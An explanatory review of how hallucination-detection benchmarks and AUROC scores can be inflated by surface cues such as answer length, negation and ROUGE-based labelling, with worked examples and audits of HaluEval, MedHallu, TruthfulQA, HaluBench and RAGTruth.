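# Artifact controls for hallucination-detection benchmarks: does a detector's AUROC reflect the model's internals or the surface of the text?

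## What does a hallucination detector's AUROC measure, and how can surface format raise it?

A hallucination is all or part of a language model's answer that is false or unsupported by the source text the model was given. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives an example of each kind: a model may make up a reference, or its summary may include information that is not in the document. Both kinds can be fluent, so readers cannot identify them by how they sound, and researchers have built automatic detectors. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be a hallucination.

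To compare detectors, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are collections of questions and answers with each answer labeled correct or hallucinated. They usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is high when the detector tends to score hallucinated answers higher than correct ones. In several widely used benchmarks, however, the hallucinated answers are also longer than the correct ones or open with a negation less often. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them can be told apart from correct answers without considering their meaning. A property such as length, which can be measured without knowing whether the answer is true, is a surface cue. When the cue correlates with the label because of how the benchmark was built, the correlation is an artifact, and a detector that responds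 only to the cue can get a high AUROC.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, sorts detectors by how much access to the model they need. Some use the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, since a run of low probabilities suggests that the model was unsure. Others ask the model the same question several times and measure agreement between the sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. Probes need the most access, because they are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, its hidden states. Most of the argument about artifacts concerns probes, because they often score highest and researchers draw the strongest conclusions from them.

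### Counting pairs

A hallucination detector's AUROC is the share of all pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer in which the hallucinated answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives about 0.5, a perfect detector gets 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones. This interpretation comes from medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (*Radiology*, 1982) showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject is ranked with greater suspicion than a randomly chosen healthy one.

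Six invented answers are enough to work the figure by hand.

| | Hallucinated answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Length in words | 12, 9, 4 | 5, 2, 1 |

Suppose a detector scores three hallucinated answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives nine pairs. The hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three correct ones, so six pairs are in the right order. The one at 0.4 scores above 0.3 and 0.2 but below 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

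The area under the ROC curve is the same number. To draw the curve, a user flags every answer scoring above some threshold, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots the share of hallucinations caught (vertical axis) against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged (horizontal axis). After the user flags the hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.7, the curve is at a height of 2/3. Flagging the correct answer at 0.6 moves it a third of the way across at that height, flagging the hallucination at 0.4 raises it to 1, and flagging the last two correct answers moves it across the remaining two thirds. The area underneath is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9.

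Ranking the answers by word count instead of detector score also gives an AUROC of 8/9. The hallucinated answers of 12 and 9 words are longer than every correct answer, and the one of 4 words is longer than two of the three. In this example, the detector scores and word counts put all six answers in the same order, so no statistic computed from the ranking could distinguish a detector that assesses the content of a claim from one that counts words. Telling them apart requires changing the test, for example by making the correct answers as long as the hallucinated ones or by comparing only answers of similar length.

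*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a comparison of the latter kind on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents and human annotators then checked. Length alone ranks those answers with an AUROC of 0.664. But comparing only answers from the same tenth of the length distribution lowers the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length evidently explains little of the probe's ranking. A cue in the data is therefore a reason to test a detector, but the detector may not rely on it much. This test covers only length, and *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that its training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so the probe might still track some habit of the annotators.

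Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, their scale does not affect it, and computing it does not require choosing a threshold. It also does not change with the proportion of hallucinated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) chose it for these reasons in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detection methods on six collections of answers, because only some of the collections are evenly balanced. These properties make detectors easier to compare, though some of them become drawbacks when someone wants to use a detector.

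### What a probe has to work with

Each layer of a language model computes a vector called a hidden state for each token. This vector is typically several thousand numbers long and depends on that token and the ones before it. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, collects the hidden state there for many labelled answers, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels. The standard version, set out in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), uses a single weighted sum. It estimates the probability of a hallucination as σ(*w*·*u*), where *u* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of learned weights, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

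The token position at which a hidden state is taken affects what information it can contain. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of questions in mixed Hindi and English, takes hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and at the last token of the finished answer. If the prompt does not contain the answer, the earlier state cannot record how long the answer turned out to be or whether it began with "No", but it can reflect cues in the question and whatever the model has already computed about its reply. The later state can record all of this.

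A model's hidden states very probably encode the surface format of the text. To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of the preceding words, including whether the sentence opened with a denial, how long it is so far, and what register it is in. Training a probe means searching the hidden states for any direction along which the two classes differ, whether that direction relates to truth or to length. If length separates the classes more cleanly, the probe will learn to use length.

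*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to probes. By this inequality, a representation computed from an input holds no more information about a target than the input does. Any information a probe finds in a fixed model's hidden states was therefore available in principle from the text, whether it reflects a real assessment of truth or only a word count. The model can make that information easier to extract by using what it learned in training. The informative comparison is therefore between the probe and a deliberately simple text classifier that can use word counts and the presence of "No" but has no factual knowledge.

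Garg made comparisons of this sort for several well-known probing studies by training classifiers on character and word sequences and measuring their accuracy, the share of correct classifications. In two datasets of true and false statements about which number is larger or smaller, the text classifier alone reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on them reveals almost nothing about the model. For probes that infer a user's age, gender or education from a conversation, the text classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98 and the published probes 0.94 to 0.98. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it fell to chance (0.49). The published probes reached 0.97 in the same test, which wording learned from the number statements cannot explain.

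A high AUROC may even reflect simple copying from the prompt. In the experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies probes for deception, the instructions at the start of the conversation state a secret bit, and a direction in the hidden states recovers that bit with an AUROC of 1.000. The paper concedes that this direction may be decoding a stored copy of the instructions rather than anything the model computed.

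### Who wrote the answer

In a teacher-forced evaluation, the model processes an answer written by someone else, and the detector uses the resulting hidden states. In a self-generated evaluation, the model under test writes the answer, and a person or another model labels it afterwards. Teacher-forced evaluation requires little labeling work because the labels come with the answers, and it lets researchers compare a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question. It can also introduce artifacts, because the correct answers often come from a reference source and the hallucinated ones from a writer told to make something up, and the two usually differ in style. Self-generated answers all come from one model, which removes differences between authors but not every surface cue. A model may well write longer answers when it is wrong, and the AUROC of 0.664 for length on RAGTruth comes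 from model-written answers.

Papers use the term "teacher-forced" in different ways. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* describes a "teacher-forced forward pass" over the model's own answer, in which the finished text goes through the model again so that the researchers can save the hidden states. The evaluated answers are still self-generated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the term more narrowly, for a collection in which the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. The risk of artifacts depends on who wrote the answer, regardless of how its tokens then reach the model.

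The choice can reverse a comparison between detectors. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models on four benchmarks with prewritten pairs of answers. A linear probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while detectors based on repeated sampling never exceeded 0.541. Aiersilan attributes this to a mismatch between the paired format and the information that sampling methods use, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If a detector samples the model's own answers to a question and scores how much they disagree, the score depends only on the question. The correct and hallucinated answers to each question therefore get the same score. Across the whole benchmark, the two classes have identical score distributions and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if the detector is good at catching the model's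 own mistakes.

### Three claims that one number may have to carry

Authors and readers take a high AUROC as support for quite different statements:

- The detector ranks the answers in this benchmark well.
- The detector will work in use, on answers that a deployed model gives to real questions.
- The detector picks up a process inside the model that has to do with truth or with support from the source.

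If the labels are right and the test answers were not used in training, the claim about the benchmark follows from the AUROC more or less by definition, and it holds for the word counter too.

Whether a detector works in practice depends on whether the pattern it learned carries over to other answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a small check with 817 TruthfulQA examples and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on prewritten answers. They then ranked answers the model had written itself, using the direction from the average hidden state of correct prewritten answers to that of hallucinated ones. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a full probe and the second from a single direction. But the single direction still averaged 0.834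 on prewritten answers across nine combinations of model and dataset, so most of the drop seems real. This does not show that a probe trained on the model's own answers would fail.

Even a ranking that carries over may work poorly in practice. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), writing about diagnostic tests, object that the AUROC does not account for how common the condition is or how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that at some threshold a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 30% are correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases. A detector can also be useful without measuring the model's internals. If a deployed model's false answers tend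 to be longer than its true ones, length is a legitimate warning sign as long as that difference persists.

The claim about the model's internals is the most popular in probe papers and the hardest to support. Aiersilan, for example, interprets the high scores as a truthfulness signal in the hidden states. But Garg points out that a model need not use the information a probe can decode from it, and Li and colleagues add that predictive performance alone does not establish what role an internal representation plays. The probes in *Grounding Probes*, including the one that reached 0.894 on RAGTruth, work on the hidden states of an observer, a separate model that processes the finished answer. They do not need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so a high score may have nothing to do with how the answer was produced.

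Lee and colleagues give five reasons to think their signal is not an artifact. Length alone reaches an AUROC of at most 0.610 on their three datasets, and removing its influence changes the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003, so length does not explain the signal, but wording still could. Their probes also fall to chance when the labels are shuffled, the pattern recurs in three different models, and detection collapses once they delete the direction they found. All of that would also happen if the direction encoded a difference in phrasing, since shuffling the labels breaks the link between phrasing and labels too, and all three models process the same texts. Their fifth reason is stronger because it is evidence about what the model uses. Pushing the model's hidden states along the direction makes its choices on TruthfulQA less truthful, and removing the direction makes them more truthful.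 However, Namjoo and colleagues found that counting negations separates true from false answers fairly well in TruthfulQA's two-choice version, so a direction that encoded negation might also shift the results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that only tests on freely written answers could rule out such confounds.

Concern about surface artifacts predates hallucination detection. In natural language inference, a system must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral case). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, the best-known dataset, where always giving the most common answer gets 34.3%. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used "nobody" and "never" for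 contradictions and wrote longer sentences for neutral hypotheses. The same study retested three strong systems on only the problems this classifier got wrong, and the best system's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and beat the most-common-answer rule on six, with 69.0% on SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that such classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, and that what they learn from one model's data transfers better to other models' data than to the human-written SNLI.

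## What surface cues do the benchmarks contain?

HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA, HaluBench and RAGTruth come up repeatedly in the debate about artifacts. Most of their surface cues come from who wrote the answers and how each answer was labeled, and the benchmarks differ in both.

### An audit with six features

Namjoo and colleagues looked for surface cues in TruthfulQA and 13 other benchmarks using the same six features, which they call SURFACE6: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, its rate of hedging words, its word count, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. They computed these features from the answer alone, without a language model.

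Namjoo and colleagues train a logistic regression, the same weighted-sum model as the standard probe, on the six features after putting them on a common scale. They divide the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so no answer is scored by a classifier that has seen it. Both answers to a question go into the same part, so the classifier never trains on one and scores the other.

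| Benchmark | Subject | AUROC of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | General knowledge | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Medical research | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (two-choice version) | Common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Natural language inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.509 |

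The same features and classifier perform near chance on BoolQ and PIQA, so the procedure does not produce a high AUROC on every dataset.

A low AUROC for SURFACE6 is weaker evidence about a benchmark's surface cues than a high one, because the six features can miss cues. On SNLI they do worse than classifiers that use all the words of the hypothesis, so SNLI contains cues they miss. Namjoo and colleagues also point out that the features cover only the answer, so they would miss a cue that appears only in comparison with the question. The lists of negations and hedges are in English, and the researchers chose the features with TruthfulQA in mind.

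### Wrong answers written to order

The strongest cue is in HaluEval. For its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 questions with their correct answers from HotpotQA, an existing dataset built on Wikipedia. They then gave ChatGPT each question, the relevant passage and the correct answer, and asked for an answer that sounded plausible but was wrong. ChatGPT did this twice per question, under two styles of instruction, and then picked the more convincing of its two attempts. Nobody labelled these answers individually. An answer from HotpotQA counts as correct and an answer from ChatGPT counts as hallucinated. (Human annotators did label a separate part of HaluEval, 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests, and found hallucinations in 977 of them.)

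HotpotQA's answers are mostly bare names and short phrases, averaging 2.3 words according to Namjoo and colleagues. ChatGPT's wrong answers average 11.2. Li and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to make the wrong answer no more than about five words longer than the right one. Even if followed, this limit would have allowed a difference in length, and ChatGPT exceeded it by almost four words on average. The instruction may also have lengthened the wrong answers by listing being too general or too specific as one of four ways to be wrong. Of the 10,000 wrong answers, 5,102 are of that type, and an answer that is too specific will usually be longer.

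The example questions in the benchmark's own test prompt show the pattern. One correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60", while a hallucinated one is a 22-word sentence that compares the lengths of two canals and opens with "No". Namjoo and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), with first documenting the length difference. That paper concludes that answer length can detect hallucinations as well as complex detectors can, but warns that longer answers may be perfectly accurate.

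Li and colleagues tried to make the wrong answers hard to spot, and by their own test they succeeded. When asked whether an answer contained hallucinated information, ChatGPT was right only 62.59% of the time. They suggested that models do badly because the hallucinated answers closely resemble the correct ones, but the two differ in length. A model that has not been trained on the benchmark has no reason to treat nine extra words as a sign of falsehood, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples learns to do so at once. Probes are also trained on labelled examples, so a benchmark that is hard for an untrained judge may still be easy for a probe. Having ChatGPT choose between its two attempts could not have removed the length cue, because it wrote both under the same length limit.

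*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar design with more safeguards. It starts from 10,000 questions in PubMedQA, a dataset drawn from the abstracts of medical papers, and takes the conclusion that PubMedQA supplies as the correct answer. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the hallucinated answer from the question, the context and the correct answer. Three other models then saw both answers, without the context, and chose the more accurate one. A hallucinated answer passed if at least one of the three chose it and a further model found that the two answers did not entail each other, which ruled out paraphrases of the correct answer. When an answer failed, GPT-4o mini gave feedback on what made it sound artificial and Qwen tried again. If no attempt passed, Pandit and colleagues kept the one most similar to the correct answer.

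Pandit and colleagues also required each hallucinated answer to be within 10% of the length of its correct counterpart. Yet Namjoo and colleagues get an AUROC of 0.710 on MedHallu from word count alone. Even if every hallucinated answer were a full 10% longer than its counterpart, word count would reach 0.71 only if the lengths of the correct answers had a standard deviation of no more than about 12% of their typical length (assuming that the logarithm of length follows a bell curve). The conclusions of medical abstracts almost certainly vary more than that. So many hallucinated answers probably broke the limit, and Pandit and colleagues describe no step that rejects an answer for its length.

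Adding the other five features raises the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.821, so length is not the only cue. The rest plausibly comes from authorship, since medical researchers wrote the correct answers and one language model wrote all the wrong ones. The three judging models could not have detected this either, because they judged one pair at a time and a stylistic habit shows only across many answers.

MedHallu's labels pose a separate problem for finding a truth signal. In 76% of cases, the hallucinated answer is a misreading of the question. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis. The hallucinated answer, that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, is true but irrelevant. A detector could catch such cases by checking whether the answer addresses the question, which is sensible but doesn't test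 whether the answer is true.

### One answer in the prompt or two

Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticize these benchmarks for a different reason, writing that HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA present the model with the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. The original HaluEval paper contradicts this for its own benchmark. In the main test, Li and colleagues show the model a question with either the correct or the hallucinated answer, chosen at random, and ask for a "Yes" or "No". They add the correct answer for contrast only in a side experiment, where ChatGPT's accuracy drops from 62.59% to 49.19%. ChatGPT also sees two answers to one question together when it chooses between its own attempts, but both of those are wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) also scores each answer independently in its multiple-choice task.

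Hussain and Kantarcioglu may be describing prompts they built themselves, since a diagram in their paper shows a prompt followed by both answers with their labels. SURFACE6 reaches 0.973 from single answers, so showing one HaluEval answer at a time would fix the double prompt but leave the length cue.

### How HaluBench inherits the cue

Benchmarks also reuse each other's answers, and the cues come along. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled HaluBench from six existing datasets to test a detector of their own. Its 14,900 examples break down as follows:

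- 10,000 come from HaluEval's question-answering part.
- 900 come from RAGTruth, 160 of them hallucinated.
- 4,000 come from FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, with 1,000 from each.

Namjoo and colleagues found that two thirds of HaluBench, 10,000 examples, is copied verbatim from HaluEval with the original labels. The six features separate the hallucinated examples from the rest with an AUROC of 0.971, so a detector can do well on them without the question or the source passage.

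The 4,000 remaining examples should be less vulnerable to a length cue. Half are correct answers from the four datasets. For the other half, Ravi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a correct answer wrong with a subtle change, which tends to preserve length. Experts who checked 200 of the examples agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Other cues are still possible. One published example, a hallucinated answer to a PubMedQA question about blood pressure, opens with "No". If GPT-4o often reversed a "Yes" in this way, an opening negation would be a sign of hallucination in these examples, whereas in TruthfulQA it is a sign of truth.

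HaluEval's weight in a HaluBench score depends on how the score is averaged. The overall accuracy that Ravi and colleagues report for their larger model, 87.4%, is the plain average of its scores on the six sources, so HaluEval has a weight of one sixth. Pooling all the examples to compute a single AUROC gives HaluEval far more weight. Because HaluEval is one of HaluBench's sources, a paper that reports good results on both may largely be reporting the same result twice.

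According to Ravi and colleagues, only the RAGTruth part of HaluBench, 6% of the total, consists of answers that models wrote without instructions to be wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead treat the whole benchmark as freely generated answers that an automated judge then labelled, and they use it as one of their two artifact-free benchmarks. Their sample has 250 hallucinated answers, but the RAGTruth part has only 160. If they kept the published answers and labels, at least 90 of the hallucinated answers in their sample came from a model instructed to answer wrongly. They also make a smaller error about MedHallu, naming GPT-4 as the writer of its answers.

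### When "No" is the right reply

In TruthfulQA, people wrote both the true and the false reference answers, so the cue cannot come from a difference between human-written and machine-written text. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a myth or misconception. They tested draft questions on GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then used that experience to write the other 380. The true reference answers come from Wikipedia or another listed source. The false ones come from the same sources and from searches for superstitions and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and an outside validator who picked the true answer in 100 pairs disagreed with them on 7%.

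Negation is a surface cue that comes from the choice of questions. When a question rests on a misconception, the true answer often denies something. For example, the true reference answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack begins with "No", and the one to what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot begins with "Nothing in particular". Lin and colleagues print eight sample questions, each with a true reference answer and a false answer from GPT-3. Five of the eight true answers contain a negation, compared with one of the false answers.

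Namjoo and colleagues audited the two-choice version from 2025, which has 790 pairs of one true and one false answer. Its designers introduced it because test-takers could exploit the original multiple-choice format, for instance by looking for the odd one out. The negation cue remains in the new format. The AUROC is 0.715 with all six features, 0.641 without the count of negations, and 0.592 without either negation feature. Removing only the feature for an opening negation lowers it to 0.714, presumably because the count also includes an opening "No". Of the other features, average word length contributes most, and removing it lowers the AUROC by 0.025.

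One can object that this is not a defect, because "No" is the correct reply to the question about coughing and a detector is right to rely on it. Namjoo and colleagues partly agree. They write that a negative answer is often appropriate in TruthfulQA and that readers should interpret the role of negation with care, but they argue that the wording in a general test of truthfulness should still not reveal so much about which answers are correct.

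The objection is right about the individual answers, but the AUROC is still not evidence that a detector recognises truth. The six-feature classifier reaches 0.715 without being given the question, so it has no way to check whether a denial is appropriate. Whether its cues work also depends on the kind of question. Lin and colleagues made control questions by changing one to three words of the originals. When asked "What can broomsticks be used for?", GPT-3 replied that they can be used for flying, and when asked the same about mops, it replied that they can be used to clean floors. Both answers are affirmations of the same form, but only the second is true. A detector trained on TruthfulQA to treat plain affirmations as likely false would flag both. Negation is fair evidence on questions about misconceptions, but elsewhere it may be useless or misleading, which is why Namjoo and colleagues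 also released a pruned version of TruthfulQA and a test set with the cues reversed.

HaluEval's length cue has no comparable defence, because a wrong answer to a HotpotQA question doesn't need to be longer than a correct one. The wrong answers are nine words longer because HotpotQA's answers are short phrases, while ChatGPT, which wrote the wrong ones, tends to write sentences.

### Cues in answers that models wrote freely

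*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes both its accurate and its hallucinated responses from the same set of six models, rather than comparing reference text with text deliberately written to be wrong. It gave each model the same 2,965 inputs and collected all 17,790 responses. The models had to answer a question from retrieved passages, describe a restaurant or bar from structured business data, or summarise a news article. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated passages in each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any, and a third review settled the larger differences. Hallucinations appear in 43.1% of the responses.

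Length is still a cue here, but it has a more legitimate connection to hallucination. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses contain more hallucinated passages on average, as one would expect if each additional claim adds a chance of error.

Two stronger cues come from pooling responses across tasks and models. Hallucinations appear in 68.6% of the business descriptions but only 29.1% of the answers to questions. GPT-4 hallucinated in 406 of its 2,965 responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 1,953. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the hallucination rate ranges from about 5% (GPT-4 answering questions) to 95% (Llama-2-13B describing businesses). Ranking every response by the rate for its combination, without looking at its claims, gives an AUROC of about 0.84, calculated from the published counts.

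Model and task describe a response's origin rather than its wording, but a probe could very likely recover much of this information from the hidden states, since a restaurant description is easy to tell from a news summary and models have recognisable styles. *Grounding Probes* compared responses of similar length, which does not by itself hold the model or task fixed. Length may predict hallucination partly because it reflects the task, since the business descriptions are both the longest responses on average and the most often hallucinated. Researchers can remove the model and task cues by computing the AUROC separately for each model and task.

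The annotation rules also create a surface cue. Some fields in the business data are empty, and some models treated an empty field as "no" and wrote that the restaurant lacks the feature. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the data do not support it, so a negation in these descriptions may indicate a hallucination, the reverse of its role in TruthfulQA. Niu and colleagues also count statements that may well be true but have no support in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. Both kinds of statement carry a special tag, so users of the benchmark can relabel them, which may change a detector's AUROC.

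## Can the correctness labels carry the surface cue?

Human annotators read every response in RAGTruth, which is slow and expensive. When a model answers thousands of benchmark questions, researchers more often use an automatic rule to decide which answers are wrong. One model writes all the answers, so differences between authors cannot affect the labels. But the rule's output may depend on an answer's length, and then the labels contain a surface cue unrelated to truth.

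### Labels from word overlap

A common rule is ROUGE, which was designed to grade summaries by their word overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. If the sequence has *m* words, the answer *n* and the reference *r*, precision is *m*/*n* and recall is *m*/*r*. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 2*m*/(*n* + *r*). Researchers count an answer as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

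Because *n* is in the denominator, extra words lower the score even when they are true. *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote the book and that it came out in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels the reply a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words falls below 0.3, however accurate it is. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

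### When the label and the detector share a bias

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) derives how labelling errors change a detector's AUROC. Let *A* be the true AUROC, *a* the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated.

Suppose first that, among answers with the same true status, labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score. Draw one answer labelled hallucinated and one labelled correct. With probability *ab* both labels are right, and the detector gives the first answer the higher score with probability *A*. With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) both labels are wrong, and the probability is 1 − *A*. In the remaining cases the two answers have the same true status, and the probability is one half. The sum simplifies to

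measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5).

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.71. The factor *a* + *b* − 1 is the same for every detector, so as long as it is positive, all AUROCs move towards 0.5 and their order stays the same.

The derivation fails if the labeling errors are related to the detector's score. Suppose the rule rejects long correct answers and the detector gives long answers high scores. The detector then ranks the mislabeled answers as suspicious and is scored as right. Detectors that respond more strongly to length benefit more, so the ranking of detectors can change. Santilli and colleagues' argument shows that the measured AUROC exceeds what unrelated errors would have produced. That value may be well below the true AUROC, so the argument doesn't establish their conclusion that the measured AUROC will exceed the true one. Their conclusion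 about rankings holds either way.

The effect can be large. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of short right, long right, short wrong and long wrong answers, so that length is unrelated to truth, while the labeling rule accepts only answers that are both right and short.

| Answer | True status | Label from the rule | Word count | Perfect detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | Correct | Correct | Low | Low |
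| Long, right | Correct | Hallucinated | High | Low |
| Short, wrong | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Low | High |
| Long, wrong | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | High | High |

Word count has an AUROC of 0.5 against the true labels, and the perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Against the rule's labels, both have an AUROC of 0.83. Word count ranks the two long answers above the short right one and ties the short wrong one with it, which gives 2.5 out of 3 pairs. The perfect detector ranks both wrong answers above the short right one and ties the long right one with it, which also gives 2.5 out of 3.

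Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they ran eight detection methods on four question-answering datasets with four models and changed only the labelling rule. The models had to reply in one brief but complete sentence, a format that ROUGE handles badly when the reference is a name or a date. Under ROUGE's F1, counting tokens or characters was competitive with the real detection methods. Counting came last when the labels came from a model judge, a second language model that compares each answer with the reference. ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3 had a rank correlation of −0.6 with answer length, while the judge's labels had almost none. Four people also rated 450 of the answers. The judge agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), about as well as they agreed with each other, while the kappa for ROUGE-L was about 0.2.

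The problem is worse for a probe, because it is both trained and tested on the labels. When Santilli and colleagues trained a probe on ROUGE-L labels, its estimates of correctness had a rank correlation of −0.7 with answer length and only 0.1 with the judge's labels. A probe of the same design trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.0 with length and 0.4 with those labels. The first probe had mostly learned to measure length, even though a single model wrote all its training answers.

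### The same answers under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then computed each detector's AUROC against both sets of labels.

Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to decide which labels to trust. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's, so the judge's labels also leave a good deal of room for error. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. These figures don't estimate either one's error rate on ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues picked the sample to include many cases where the two disagreed.

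Their best-known results are drops of up to 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for Eigenscore. Perplexity is high when a model gave its own words low probabilities, and Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ. Both drops are relative and, unusually, are calculated as a percentage of the lower score.

| Mistral on NQ-Open, no examples in the prompt | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge's labels | Absolute drop | Drop as published |
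|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.268 | 45.9% |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.204 | 30.4% |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.300 | 47.2% |

Relative to the ROUGE-based score, perplexity's drop would be 31% and Eigenscore's 23%. But chance is an AUROC of 0.5, and perplexity loses about three quarters of its advantage over chance. The table's last row points to answer length as the cause. Under ROUGE labels, answer length scored higher than all six detectors on all three datasets for this model and prompt, and its score fell more than perplexity's when the labels changed. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral.

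These are also the worst cases. ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct here, while the judge marked 39.0% correct, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted. With Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. Adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt narrowed most of the differences, presumably because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the references.

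Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 is also odd. Janiak and colleagues report that Mistral's longer answers tend to have lower perplexity, so ROUGE's bias against long answers should have made high perplexity look like a sign of a correct answer. They seem to report whichever direction works better, since no AUROC in their tables is below 0.5, even for nearly useless scores. Someone using the detector would have to know that direction in advance.

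In a separate experiment they repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers, which adds length but no content. With four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. Repetition changes the labels by lowering the F1 score. A right answer twice as long as its reference starts at 0.67, falls to 0.40 after one repetition and to 0.29 after two, when it is labelled a hallucination. The paper doesn't name the detector, although both starting values match perplexity's. The experiment shows that padding can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how much padding inflated earlier published results.

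### Length as a rival to semantic entropy

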